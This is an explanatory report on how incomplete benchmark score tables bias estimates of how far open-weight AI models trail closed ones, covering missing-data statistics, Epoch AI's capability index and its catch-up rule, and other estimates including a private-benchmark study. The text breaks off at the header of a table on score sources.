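# How Incomplete Benchmark Coverage Biases Estimates of the Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models

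## How the gap is measured and how missing scores can bias it

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Outsiders can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's product or programming interface. The strongest closed models have usually been ahead of the strongest open-weight ones, and people cite estimates of this gap in policy arguments about both.

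Most estimates of the gap start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. One widely used benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The frontier on a given date is the highest score, or the highest estimated overall capability, that any model has reached by then. Analysts draw one frontier for closed models and another for open-weight models, and the gap is the distance between the two.

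### Points and months

The gap can be measured in points or in months. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one date. The time lag is how many months earlier a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. If an open-weight model with score S comes out on date D, and a closed model first scored S or more on date T, the lag is D − T.

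In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the leading open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. That equals 8 points on Epoch's capability scale, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open and closed models can seem close to a tie when measured in months but larger when measured in index points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a tracker built on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the firm's index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

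The speed of the closed frontier determines how a score gap in points converts to a lag in months. Epoch's figures work out to a gain of about two points a month. If closed developers doubled that pace and the score gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to about two months, although open-weight models would be no closer in points. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are catching up unless the score gap shrinks too.

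Plotting lags over time also requires choosing a date for each one. OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024, and it passed several benchmark score thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed several of the same thresholds, a lag of 4.3 months. Looking backward, this lag is plotted at January 2025 and measures how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as the best open-weight model of that day. It can also be plotted at September 2024, looking forward, to measure how long open-weight models took to match the best closed model available then.

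Many readers want the forward-looking lag, since it bears on how soon today's closed capabilities will be open to all. But nobody yet knows the wait for a recently released closed model, and an analyst who plots only completed waits will plot only short ones near the present. For thresholds that closed models first crossed three months ago, any completed wait lasted three months or less, because the longer ones are still running. The chart would therefore bend downward at its right-hand end even if open models were catching up no faster than before. The backward-looking lag avoids this problem because it is already complete when it is recorded, but it leaves out every threshold that no open-weight model has yet reached, such as the stretch between 51 and 60 in the GLM-5.2 case.

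Both versions assume that the benchmark's operators tested the right models. If they had never run o1-preview, and the first closed model on record above the threshold had come out two months later, the measured lag would be 2.3 months instead of 4.3. If they had instead skipped R1, and the next open-weight model above the threshold had come out two months after it, the measured lag would be 6.3 months.

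An estimate *understates* the gap when it makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, and *overstates* it when it makes them look further behind. Leaving out o1-preview's score leads to an understatement, while leaving out R1's leads to an overstatement.

### How empty the score table is

Benchmark testing is usually incomplete. Analysts keep results in a score table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each cell contains a score or is empty, and coverage is the share of cells that contain a score.

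Epoch's fit of late 2025 used 1,103 scores for 126 models and 37 benchmarks, which covers about 24% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method behind Epoch's scale, used a somewhat larger table with lower coverage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) made the widest search for scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They started with a handful of recent models, read every official document about each, added any competitors mentioned there, and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They then checked the main public leaderboards for whatever was still missing.

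| Score table | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, late 2025 | 126 | 37 | 1,103 | 24% |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, all results found | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| The same, at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| The same, at least 20 per model and 12 per benchmark | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |

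A larger table from around September 2026 was 6% full, with an average of about six scores per test-taker. It added groups of human test-takers and split each model's results into separate rows by reasoning setting, which leaves fewer scores in each row.

Coverage depends partly on the analyst's choices, as the last three rows of the table show. Removing models and benchmarks raises it from 7.6% to 47.8%. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores before fitting. Epoch's current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it also leaves out models with fewer than four scores. The rule is sensible, since an estimate from two scores would be mostly noise. But a strong new open-weight model that few people have tested will be missing from the frontier, and the gap will look larger until the model has enough scores.

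The number of models that can be compared like for like falls quickly as more benchmarks are included. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched their 84-model table for the largest blocks with no missing scores. They found 42 models that shared four benchmarks, 11 that shared seven, and only six that shared thirteen. The available scores are also concentrated, because everyone tests popular models on popular benchmarks, while one corner of the table is almost empty. The table has plenty of both open-weight models (35) and closed models (47), but two models often have few benchmarks in common.

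### Two models and two tests

An example shows how a missing score can bias the measured gap. A closed model scores 90 on an easy test and 50 on a hard one, averaging 70. If someone ran an open-weight model on both, it would score 85 and 35, averaging 60. The true gap between the averages is 10 points.

Now suppose the open-weight model has a score only on the easy test. Its average is 85, so it appears to beat the closed model by 15 points. Comparing the two models only on the test they share puts the closed model ahead by 5 points. This is more accurate, but it is still half the true gap because it leaves out the test on which the closed model had its larger advantage.

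The same arithmetic covers the other cells. Positive numbers mean that the closed model is ahead.

| Missing score | Gap in raw averages | Gap on the shared test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Open-weight model, hard test | −15 | 5 |
| Open-weight model, easy test | 35 | 15 |
| Closed model, hard test | 30 | 5 |
| Closed model, easy test | −10 | 15 |

With raw averages, the direction of the error depends on which model is missing a score and on which test. If the analyst compares only tests that both models have scores for, the direction depends only on which test remains. In this example, using only the easy test understates the gap, and using only the hard test overstates it. Real benchmarks may not follow this pattern, because on a test so hard that every model scores near zero, the gap in points would also be near zero.

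A third option is to fill the empty cell with a prediction, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose that other models scoring 85 on the easy test average 41 on the hard one. Entering 41 gives the open-weight model an average of 63 and a gap of 7 points, which is closer to the truth than either of the earlier answers. In general, if x is the value entered, the gap is 27.5 − x/2, so every two points of error in the prediction change the gap by one point.

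The formula also shows that the filled cells establish little without an assumption about the empty ones. If x can be anything from 0 to 100, the gap could be anywhere from 27.5 points in favour of the closed model to 22.5 points in favour of the open-weight one. For a model with 24% coverage, the average over all benchmarks could fall anywhere in a range 76 points wide. The extremes are implausible, but every estimate of the gap that spans more benchmarks than the models share depends on some assumption, stated or unstated, about the empty cells.

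A capability index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, adjusted for how hard each benchmark is. The index estimates that difficulty from the models tested on several benchmarks, so it can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In the example, an index would adjust for the 85 coming from an easy test, so it would not show a 15-point lead for the open-weight model. But the model's rating would be based only on the easy score, which in effect means assuming that it does about as well on the hard test as that score suggests.

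### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Whether that assumption is safe depends on why the cell is empty. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that the process was totally random. Statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds that go back to Rubin's paper, though the names took longer to settle. The 1976 paper does not mention "missing completely at random", as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. In the definitions that follow, Y is the complete score table, including unobserved scores, and M is the pattern of filled and empty cells.

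Scores are missing completely at random when the chance that a cell is empty does not depend on any score, observed or missing. In symbols, P(M | Y) = P(M). This happens when an evaluator has the budget for only half the runs and picks them at random, or when a server fault wipes out a random batch of results. Scores missing in this way make the estimated gap less precise. In the two-test example, if a coin toss decides which of the open-weight model's scores goes missing, the raw averages give a gap of −15 half the time and 35 the other half. These average 10, the true gap. Each estimate is off by 25, but the errors cancel over many models and many tosses.

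Scores are "missing at random" when the chance that a cell is empty depends only on data the analyst can see. The name is confusing because the condition is weaker than it suggests. P(M | Y) may vary with the filled cells, but not with the contents of the empty ones. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of students who do badly on a calculus pre-test and tend to drop out before the final test. Among students with the same pre-test score, who drops out is random.

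Similarly, a benchmark evaluator may be more willing to pay for an expensive, hard test when a model has done well on a cheap, easy one. The raw average on the hard test will then be too high, because weaker models seldom took it. An analyst can correct for this by comparing models with the same score on the easy test. Epoch AI's own testing may be an example. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, published when the index launched, explained that staff prioritized frontier models and that coverage of smaller models was "spottier". If a model's size and earlier scores fully explain whether it was tested, the absent scores are missing at random.

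Rubin showed that missing at random is enough for methods that fit a statistical model by likelihood or Bayesian updating, as Epoch's index now does. This holds only if the quantities that govern which cells are empty are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Simpler methods, such as a plain average of the available scores, need a stronger assumption. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* warns that most quick fixes are safe only when data are missing completely at random and can otherwise give biased answers.

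Scores are missing not at random when the chance that a cell is empty depends on the unseen score itself, even after the analyst has accounted for all the visible data. Suppose two developers have models that score 85 on the easy test, and each runs the hard test privately. One gets 47 and publishes it, and the other gets 35 and leaves it out of the release notes. If enough developers do this, the published hard-test scores of models at 85 average 41, while the average for all such models is lower. The imputed 41 in the example is then too high for the open model whose score was withheld, and a gap of 10 points is estimated as 7. When closed developers withhold low scores, the imputed scores for closed models are too high and the gap is overstated. Cells are also empty for reasons other than developers' choices, and these push the estimate in other directions.

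An analyst cannot tell from the filled cells whether the rest are missing at random or missing not at random, because the answer depends on scores that nobody has seen. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* describes Rubin's version of the missing-at-random condition as untestable. This limits what even very good predictions can establish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool that fills the empty cells of their table, with a typical error of only 4.6 points. They measured that error by hiding half of each model's known scores and trying to recover them, so every score they hid was one that somebody had chosen to publish. The test shows that published scores are predictable from other published scores, but not that unpublished scores follow the same pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves describe the output as what the public table would extrapolate to, as opposed to what a controlled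 re-run would find.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tries a method from economics for data that are missing not at random on benchmark tables. The method uses one equation to predict whether a score is reported and another to predict the score itself, and it estimates the correlation between their errors. A correlation of zero means that scores are missing at random, while a positive correlation means that reported scores tend to be higher than the observed variables would predict.

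Estimating the correlation reliably requires a variable that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself. In Howe's simulations, where the true values were known, the correction removed almost all of the bias when it had such a variable and left most of it in place when it did not. The public tables, which Howe took from Papers with Code, a site that gathered results from machine-learning papers, contained no such variable. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus one, a common sign that the data cannot determine it. The other estimates included 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation, so even the direction of the bias was unstable.

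Those tables compare research methods on datasets such as ImageNet, so their numbers do not apply to DeepSeek and OpenAI. The same obstacle exists for language models, though, because public tables of their scores also depend on what people chose to report. Howe suggests page limits at publication venues and the release dates of datasets as variables that might affect whether a score is reported without affecting the score itself. Benchmark release dates are a natural counterpart for language models, since a model's launch report could not have included a benchmark that came out later, however well the model would have done on it.

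## The case that open models trail by three to four months

The best-known small estimates, which put open-weight models three to four months behind closed ones, come from indices that combine many benchmarks. The argument for these estimates starts with the problems of relying on a single benchmark.

### Why use an index

A single benchmark stays useful for only a short time. When almost every model scores near 0% or near 100%, models with very different abilities get nearly the same score, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale it uses to measure the gap. Once the best open-weight and closed models both score near the top of a test, the measured gap is close to zero whatever the real difference. An analyst can move to a harder test, but then has two short records and no obvious way to join them.

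Scores on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average that Artificial Analysis publishes, are hard to compare over time because the firm keeps replacing the tests in it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions between January and November 2026. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond in September and Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very hard questions, in October. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the top open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54 points, 6 behind GPT-5.5. By mid-June the firm had changed versions, and GLM-5.2, then at the open frontier, scored 51, so comparing the two scores directly would make open-weight models appear to have got worse in seven weeks.

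Epoch's index avoids this by fitting all the scores together and keeping the old tests. At launch, Epoch AI said the index still included benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, which are far too easy for recent models but connect them to older ones. The index sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and a 10-point gain is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

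An index also uses more of the evidence, because it can include scores on tests that few models took. Comparing models only on the few tests they all took discards most scores. A single outlier distorts a rating based on a dozen benchmarks less than one based on two.

Developers may publish only their flattering results, and Epoch AI accepts that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It therefore adds its own test runs and the results of independent leaderboards, which are "reported regardless of outcome". This is a good answer for the models that these sources cover, but somebody still has to decide which models to test.

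### Epoch AI's two estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the leading open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was about 7 ECI points. Its interval ran from 0 to 14 points, so the data were barely enough to show a gap.

Epoch plotted the two frontiers against time, starting in 2023. It measured the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines at each score both had reached, and averaged the results. It measured the score gap as the vertical distance between them on each date. The averages cover very different episodes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, but DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months.

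Epoch added that the gap at the time of writing probably looked larger than it was, because two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, had too few test results for an index score. Epoch expected both to score higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1.

Later scores support the general point, but not the guess about gpt-oss-120b. In the table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, slightly below R1 at 142.2. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, three months before the October analysis, scores 145.8. R1 was about 10 points below GPT-5 on October's scores, while on the later scores the best open-weight model available in October 2025 was at most about 4 points below GPT-5. Of this reduction, 2.6 points come from a rise in R1's own rating between the two tables, and 3.6 come from the switch to Qwen. More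 than half of the apparent gap that autumn therefore disappeared because of changes in the scores and the models covered, not because of new releases.

The May 2026 estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and uses a different procedure. For each day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by then and finds the most recent earlier date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average lag over all the days. The 8-point score gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

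The score gap is easy to recompute from the published scores. The table below counts a model as open-weight only if Epoch marks it that way.

| From (2026) | Best open-weight model | Best model overall | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 February | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 7.7 |
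| 19 February | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 March | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of days each row lasted, is 8.2 points. (Epoch's table leaves blank whether GLM-5.1, at 149.9 from 7 April, is open-weight. Counting it as open would lower the average to 8.1.) In under five months, the gap ranged from 6 to 9.5 points, and only two model families, Kimi and DeepSeek, set the open frontier. Without a score for Kimi K2.5, the index would have shown a gap of well over 10 points in early March.

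Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the move from three months to four as a slight widening. The evidence for that is weak, because four months is well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and the two methods average different things. The October method weights each score that open-weight models had reached equally, while the May method weights each day equally, including the days spent waiting for the next open release.

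The May figure is also getting old. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the general gap. The closed frontier had advanced by then. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and that two other closed models scored higher.

### Estimates from other data

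Two analyses from the autumn of 2026 arrive at similar figures without using Epoch's scores to calculate the lag. The more recent is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), who writes about and teaches machine learning. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score.

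Because the tests in the Intelligence Index change, Raschka instead used the same firm's Progress Index v1. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations, so it belongs to the same family of methods as Epoch's index.

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days, or about three months, earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

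The lags at release were 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Raschka also gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These five lags average 107 days, or 3.5 months, but they are selected examples.

An open-weight model's lag is smallest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 days to 93 in its first month. If the model stays at the open frontier for 90 days, its lag over that period will average about 109 days, or 3.6 months. That average is fairer to compare with Epoch's four months than the lag at release.

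The difference between Kimi and Ergo also shows how much the result depends on one well-tested model. If Artificial Analysis had not yet scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model would have been the open leader, and the measured lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days.

The other estimate, about 4.4 months, comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, published in September 2026. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has long promoted open-source software and openly favors it. The estimate is based on data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can handle, with length defined as the time skilled people need for the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours.

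Mozilla fitted separate trends to closed and open-weight models. The closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lead multiplies the horizon by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so a closed model could handle tasks about 74% longer than an open-weight model released at the same time.

This looks like useful support for Epoch AI, since it is based on task lengths rather than an index of percentages. METR's measure is also easier to interpret. When Epoch launched the ECI, it admitted that its own scale was abstract and that METR's had "a nice concrete interpretation", although METR's covered a narrower set of skills.

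The estimates agree in months but differ somewhat in size. By Epoch AI's rough conversion from the time of the launch, one doubling of the time horizon went with a gain of 5 ECI points. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, or about 4 ECI points, which is half of Epoch's average gap and closer to the 5-point gap that Mozilla read off Epoch's index on 1 September 2026. The gap may really have been smaller in September than in the spring, but the conversion is too rough to settle this.

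Mozilla's trend for open-weight models is also steeper than its trend for closed models, with the open-weight horizon doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is hard to believe on this evidence, which suggests that the 4.4-month figure is approximate. Mozilla calls the calculation a "simplified reproduction".

### What counts as catching up

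Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends heavily on its rule for when an open-weight model counts as level with an older leading closed model. The rule uses the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty. Epoch AI draws many new sets of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index to each set. The two models count as level if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

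Comparing the two models within the same refit is sensible because it cancels out errors that shift the whole scale. Single scores have wide 90% intervals. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 has an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and even GPT-5, which helps to fix the scale, has one from 146.4 to 157.6. Much of this uncertainty is therefore probably shared by all recent models.

Some tolerance is also reasonable because near-ties are common on this scale. Epoch's May table has GLM-5.1 at 149.94 and GPT-5 at 150.00. Under a rule that required a higher score, GLM-5.1 would not count as having caught up, because of a difference of 0.06 points. In the October analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126.

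But the 5% rule is generous, because an open-weight model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The effect can be written as a formula. Let G be the score gap today and r the number of points by which the closed frontier rises each month. Let s be the standard error of the difference between the open-weight model and the older closed model, meaning the typical size of the error in that difference. If the errors follow a bell curve, the open-weight model wins at least 5% of the comparisons whenever its score is no more than 1.645 × s below the older model's. The measured lag is then

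lag = (G − 1.645 × s) / r.

Epoch's headline figures imply an r of two points a month, which is too high because the 8 points cover the whole gap, while the four months exclude the part within the tolerance. Dividing the 8 points by six months gives about 1.3 points a month. The frontier score rose at a similar rate, from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month.

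The next table is an illustration with invented standard errors, G fixed at 8 points and r fixed at 1.3. Epoch's real standard errors will differ from model to model. The last column uses the reverse rule, under which the open-weight model must win at least 95% of the comparisons.

| Standard error of the difference | Deficit that still counts as level | Lag, 5% rule | Lag, higher score required | Lag, 95% rule |
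|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.2 months | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 months | 6.2 months | 8.2 months |
| 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 months | 6.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 4.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 6.2 months | 12.4 months |

Each model's ability is the same in every row, and only the uncertainty changes. Under the 5% rule, more uncertainty always shortens the estimated lag. At a standard error of 4.9 points, the open-weight model counts as level with the current frontier even though it is 8 points below it.

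Thin coverage is one of the main sources of that uncertainty. If the errors in a model's scores are independent, the error in its rating shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of scores. A model with four scores, the fewest that Epoch accepts, has about twice the error of one with sixteen. If most of the error in the comparison comes from the open-weight model, going from sixteen scores to four corresponds to moving from the second row to the third, which shortens the estimated lag by two months.

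Scores missing completely at random normally only make estimates less precise. Under the 5% rule, they also shorten the estimated lag on average, because greater uncertainty makes the rule more likely to count the open-weight model as having caught up. Having few scores for the older closed model has the same effect, since the uncertainty in the comparison comes from both models.

This matters most for new open-weight models, which set the open frontier soon after release, when they have the fewest scores. As evaluators add results, the standard error falls and the measured lag can grow, even if the model's rating doesn't change.

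A strong new open model can make the gap look too large while it has fewer than four scores, because it is left out, and too small once it has four. In June 2026, for example, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a set of charts based on the ECI, had no point for GLM-5.2 because Epoch had not scored it yet.

Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a tolerance can have a larger effect than the smooth formula suggests. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had passed that level by 18 November 2025, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. If the rule allowed a deficit of 3 points, Kimi would count as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. The lag would then be only 2.4 months, counted from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models.

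The six-month figure seems a better estimate of what most people want to know, which is how long ago closed models were about as good as today's best open ones. It can change sharply when scores are close, and it may be slightly too long because the highest closed scores tend to come from models whose results happened to come out well. But uncertainty alone does not consistently bias it in one direction. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag that the data do not clearly rule out. Epoch compares the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which also suggests a longer lag because OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

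The 5% rule does not explain all of the small estimates. Raschka's method, which has no such tolerance and uses a different set of tests, still gives a lag of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes a lag of three or four months at the end of 2026 plausible, at least for the best open-weight model soon after its release.

### Why Epoch thinks its figure may be too low

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May estimate may understate the gap. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the public cannot see. Epoch thinks a plausible explanation is that open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public tests, which supply much of the index. Epoch's guide to the index gives the same warning, that the gap "could be understated".

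The second concerns models missing from the comparison. The index covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a score on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index but not on the general one. Raschka gives a similar caution about his own figures, since the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

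The interval of 7 to 11 points reflects neither problem. The bootstrap draws only on scores already in the table, so it measures how much the estimate would move if those scores had come out somewhat differently. It cannot account for a closed model that nobody outside the company has tested, or for the score an open-weight model would have got on questions its developer had never seen.

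## The case that the gap is larger than public scores show

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so copies may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train on thousands of similar problems. Either can raise the model's score more than it improves the model's ability on other tasks. Private benchmarks make both harder. If Epoch is right to suspect that open-weight developers work harder on public tests, and if most of their models' scores come from such tests, the gap in the score table will be smaller than the real one.

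The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Two dozen of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested long documents or cybersecurity, and the only mathematics was in MathVision and two general sets of hard questions. Epoch AI then ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, its private set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old closed model.

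Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American labs do, because they want to appear always just behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting, since the models are strong.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation, may also cause public scores to understate the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that distilled models may do well on a particular set of benchmarks but less well in general. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen2.5 models, the apparent saving in training compute was several-fold on GPQA but multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Someone who saw only the MATH scores would have greatly overestimated the general gain.

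### Seventeen benchmarks

The most detailed attempt to measure how the lag differs between private and public benchmarks is *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post by the team that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Ihle (2026), who built WeirdML, announced the results on 28 May, a day before Epoch AI published its four-month estimate. Using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, the post estimates a lag of 8 to 10 months on the 8 private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the 9 public ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

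The method extends one that an earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, applied to WeirdML alone. The team sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percentage points from 5% upwards. For each threshold, it measures the lag between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. Each completed lag is one data point, dated by the release of the open model, so the lags are backward-looking. If the same two models were first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts the pair only once. It then draws one smoothed curve through the points from private benchmarks and another through those from public benchmarks.

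Suppose that closed models first passed 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on a test ten, eight, six and four months ago, each time with a new model. Today an open-weight model jumps from the old open record of 10% straight to 30%. This produces four data points averaging seven months, although the new model is level with a closed model only four months old. This puzzled one reader of the post, who asked how Kimi K2.5 could have a ten-month point on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, when closed models released much later had only just beaten it. The team replied that Kimi was less than ten months behind, but was the first open model to reach a score that closed models had reached ten months earlier.

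An average like this describes the whole period between open releases better than it describes the day an open model comes out, so the 8 to 10 months should be compared with Epoch's averages over many days, not with Raschka's lags at release. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, its figure was six months, the top of the team's public range.

The trend rests on only six or seven points per benchmark, spread over about three years, and many of the early scores are self-reported. The points are also not independent, because one strong release can cross thresholds on several benchmarks on the same day. R1 did this, so the low point in January 2025 depends heavily on a single model. The team is somewhat reassured that two sets of benchmarks with no test in common show nearly the same trend. But both sets cover the same models, so a release like R1 would lower both curves.

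### Untested models and Claude's judgement

Benchmark operators often skip important models, and each omission can distort these waits just as leaving out o1-preview or R1 would. In the example above, suppose an open-weight model released three months ago would have scored 20%, but nobody ran it. The correct average would then be 5.5 months instead of seven.

For each threshold, the team asked whether the two models on record would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had included every relevant model. It rejected the data point if a major missing model would probably have changed the lag substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements and wrote a justification for each. The team then checked them by hand and overruled some, always to accept a point it thought Opus had been too cautious in rejecting.

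This is a loose form of imputation, even though no number goes into an empty cell. To decide whether an untested model would have crossed 20%, the judge must roughly estimate its score, often from public benchmarks. If open-weight models do worse on private tests than their public scores suggest, the judge will overestimate the untested ones and throw out thresholds that the model on record was in fact the first open model to cross. Those thresholds tend to have long lags, because they are the ones where an open model seems to have arrived late, so throwing them out would make the private lag too short.

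Accepting doubtful points carries the opposite risk. If the missing model is an open one that would have crossed the threshold earlier, the accepted lag is too long. Every time the team overruled a decision, it restored a point, but it is hard to say whether this raised the private average without knowing which models were missing. Rejecting points can also bias the average, even when every judgement is right. The remaining thresholds give a fair average only if the true lags at the rejected ones were similar, and a benchmark's operators may skip models for reasons related to how well they would do.

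DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much one missing score can affect the estimated gap. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, had no ARC-AGI-2 score for it, but a reader of the post pointed out that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had measured 46%. The reader calculated that an official score near 46% would add data points showing a gap of about five months, measured from closed models released in November 2025, and perhaps one showing a gap of eight or nine months. The team agreed, and said it had expected DeepSeek V4 to shorten the gap more than it had so far. It had not used CAISI's score because the testing conditions differed. On the same test, CAISI measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6, whose official score was about 69%.

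The team has put its data, code and reasons online, so others can check the judgements. The simplest check is to draw the curves with every threshold, then with only those that Opus 4.7 accepted, and then with the final selection. If the private lag stays near nine months each time, the judgements have little effect on it. A second judge could also review the same thresholds without seeing the lags or knowing which benchmarks are private. This may be worth doing because Opus is a closed model from one of the companies in the comparison.

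Someone could also test the judge's skill by taking a benchmark with nearly complete coverage, deleting a model known to have crossed a threshold first, and checking whether the judge notices that the remaining record is unreliable. Like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test of their prediction tool, this would cover only models that somebody chose to evaluate. To settle the other cases, evaluators would have to run the absent models on the private benchmarks and compare the results with what the judge expected.

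### Private questions that closed developers may have seen

The two sets of benchmarks differ in more than secrecy. Opus wrote the post's audit of where the scores came from, and the team lightly edited it. The table below sorts the 17 benchmarks by the audit's verdicts.

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
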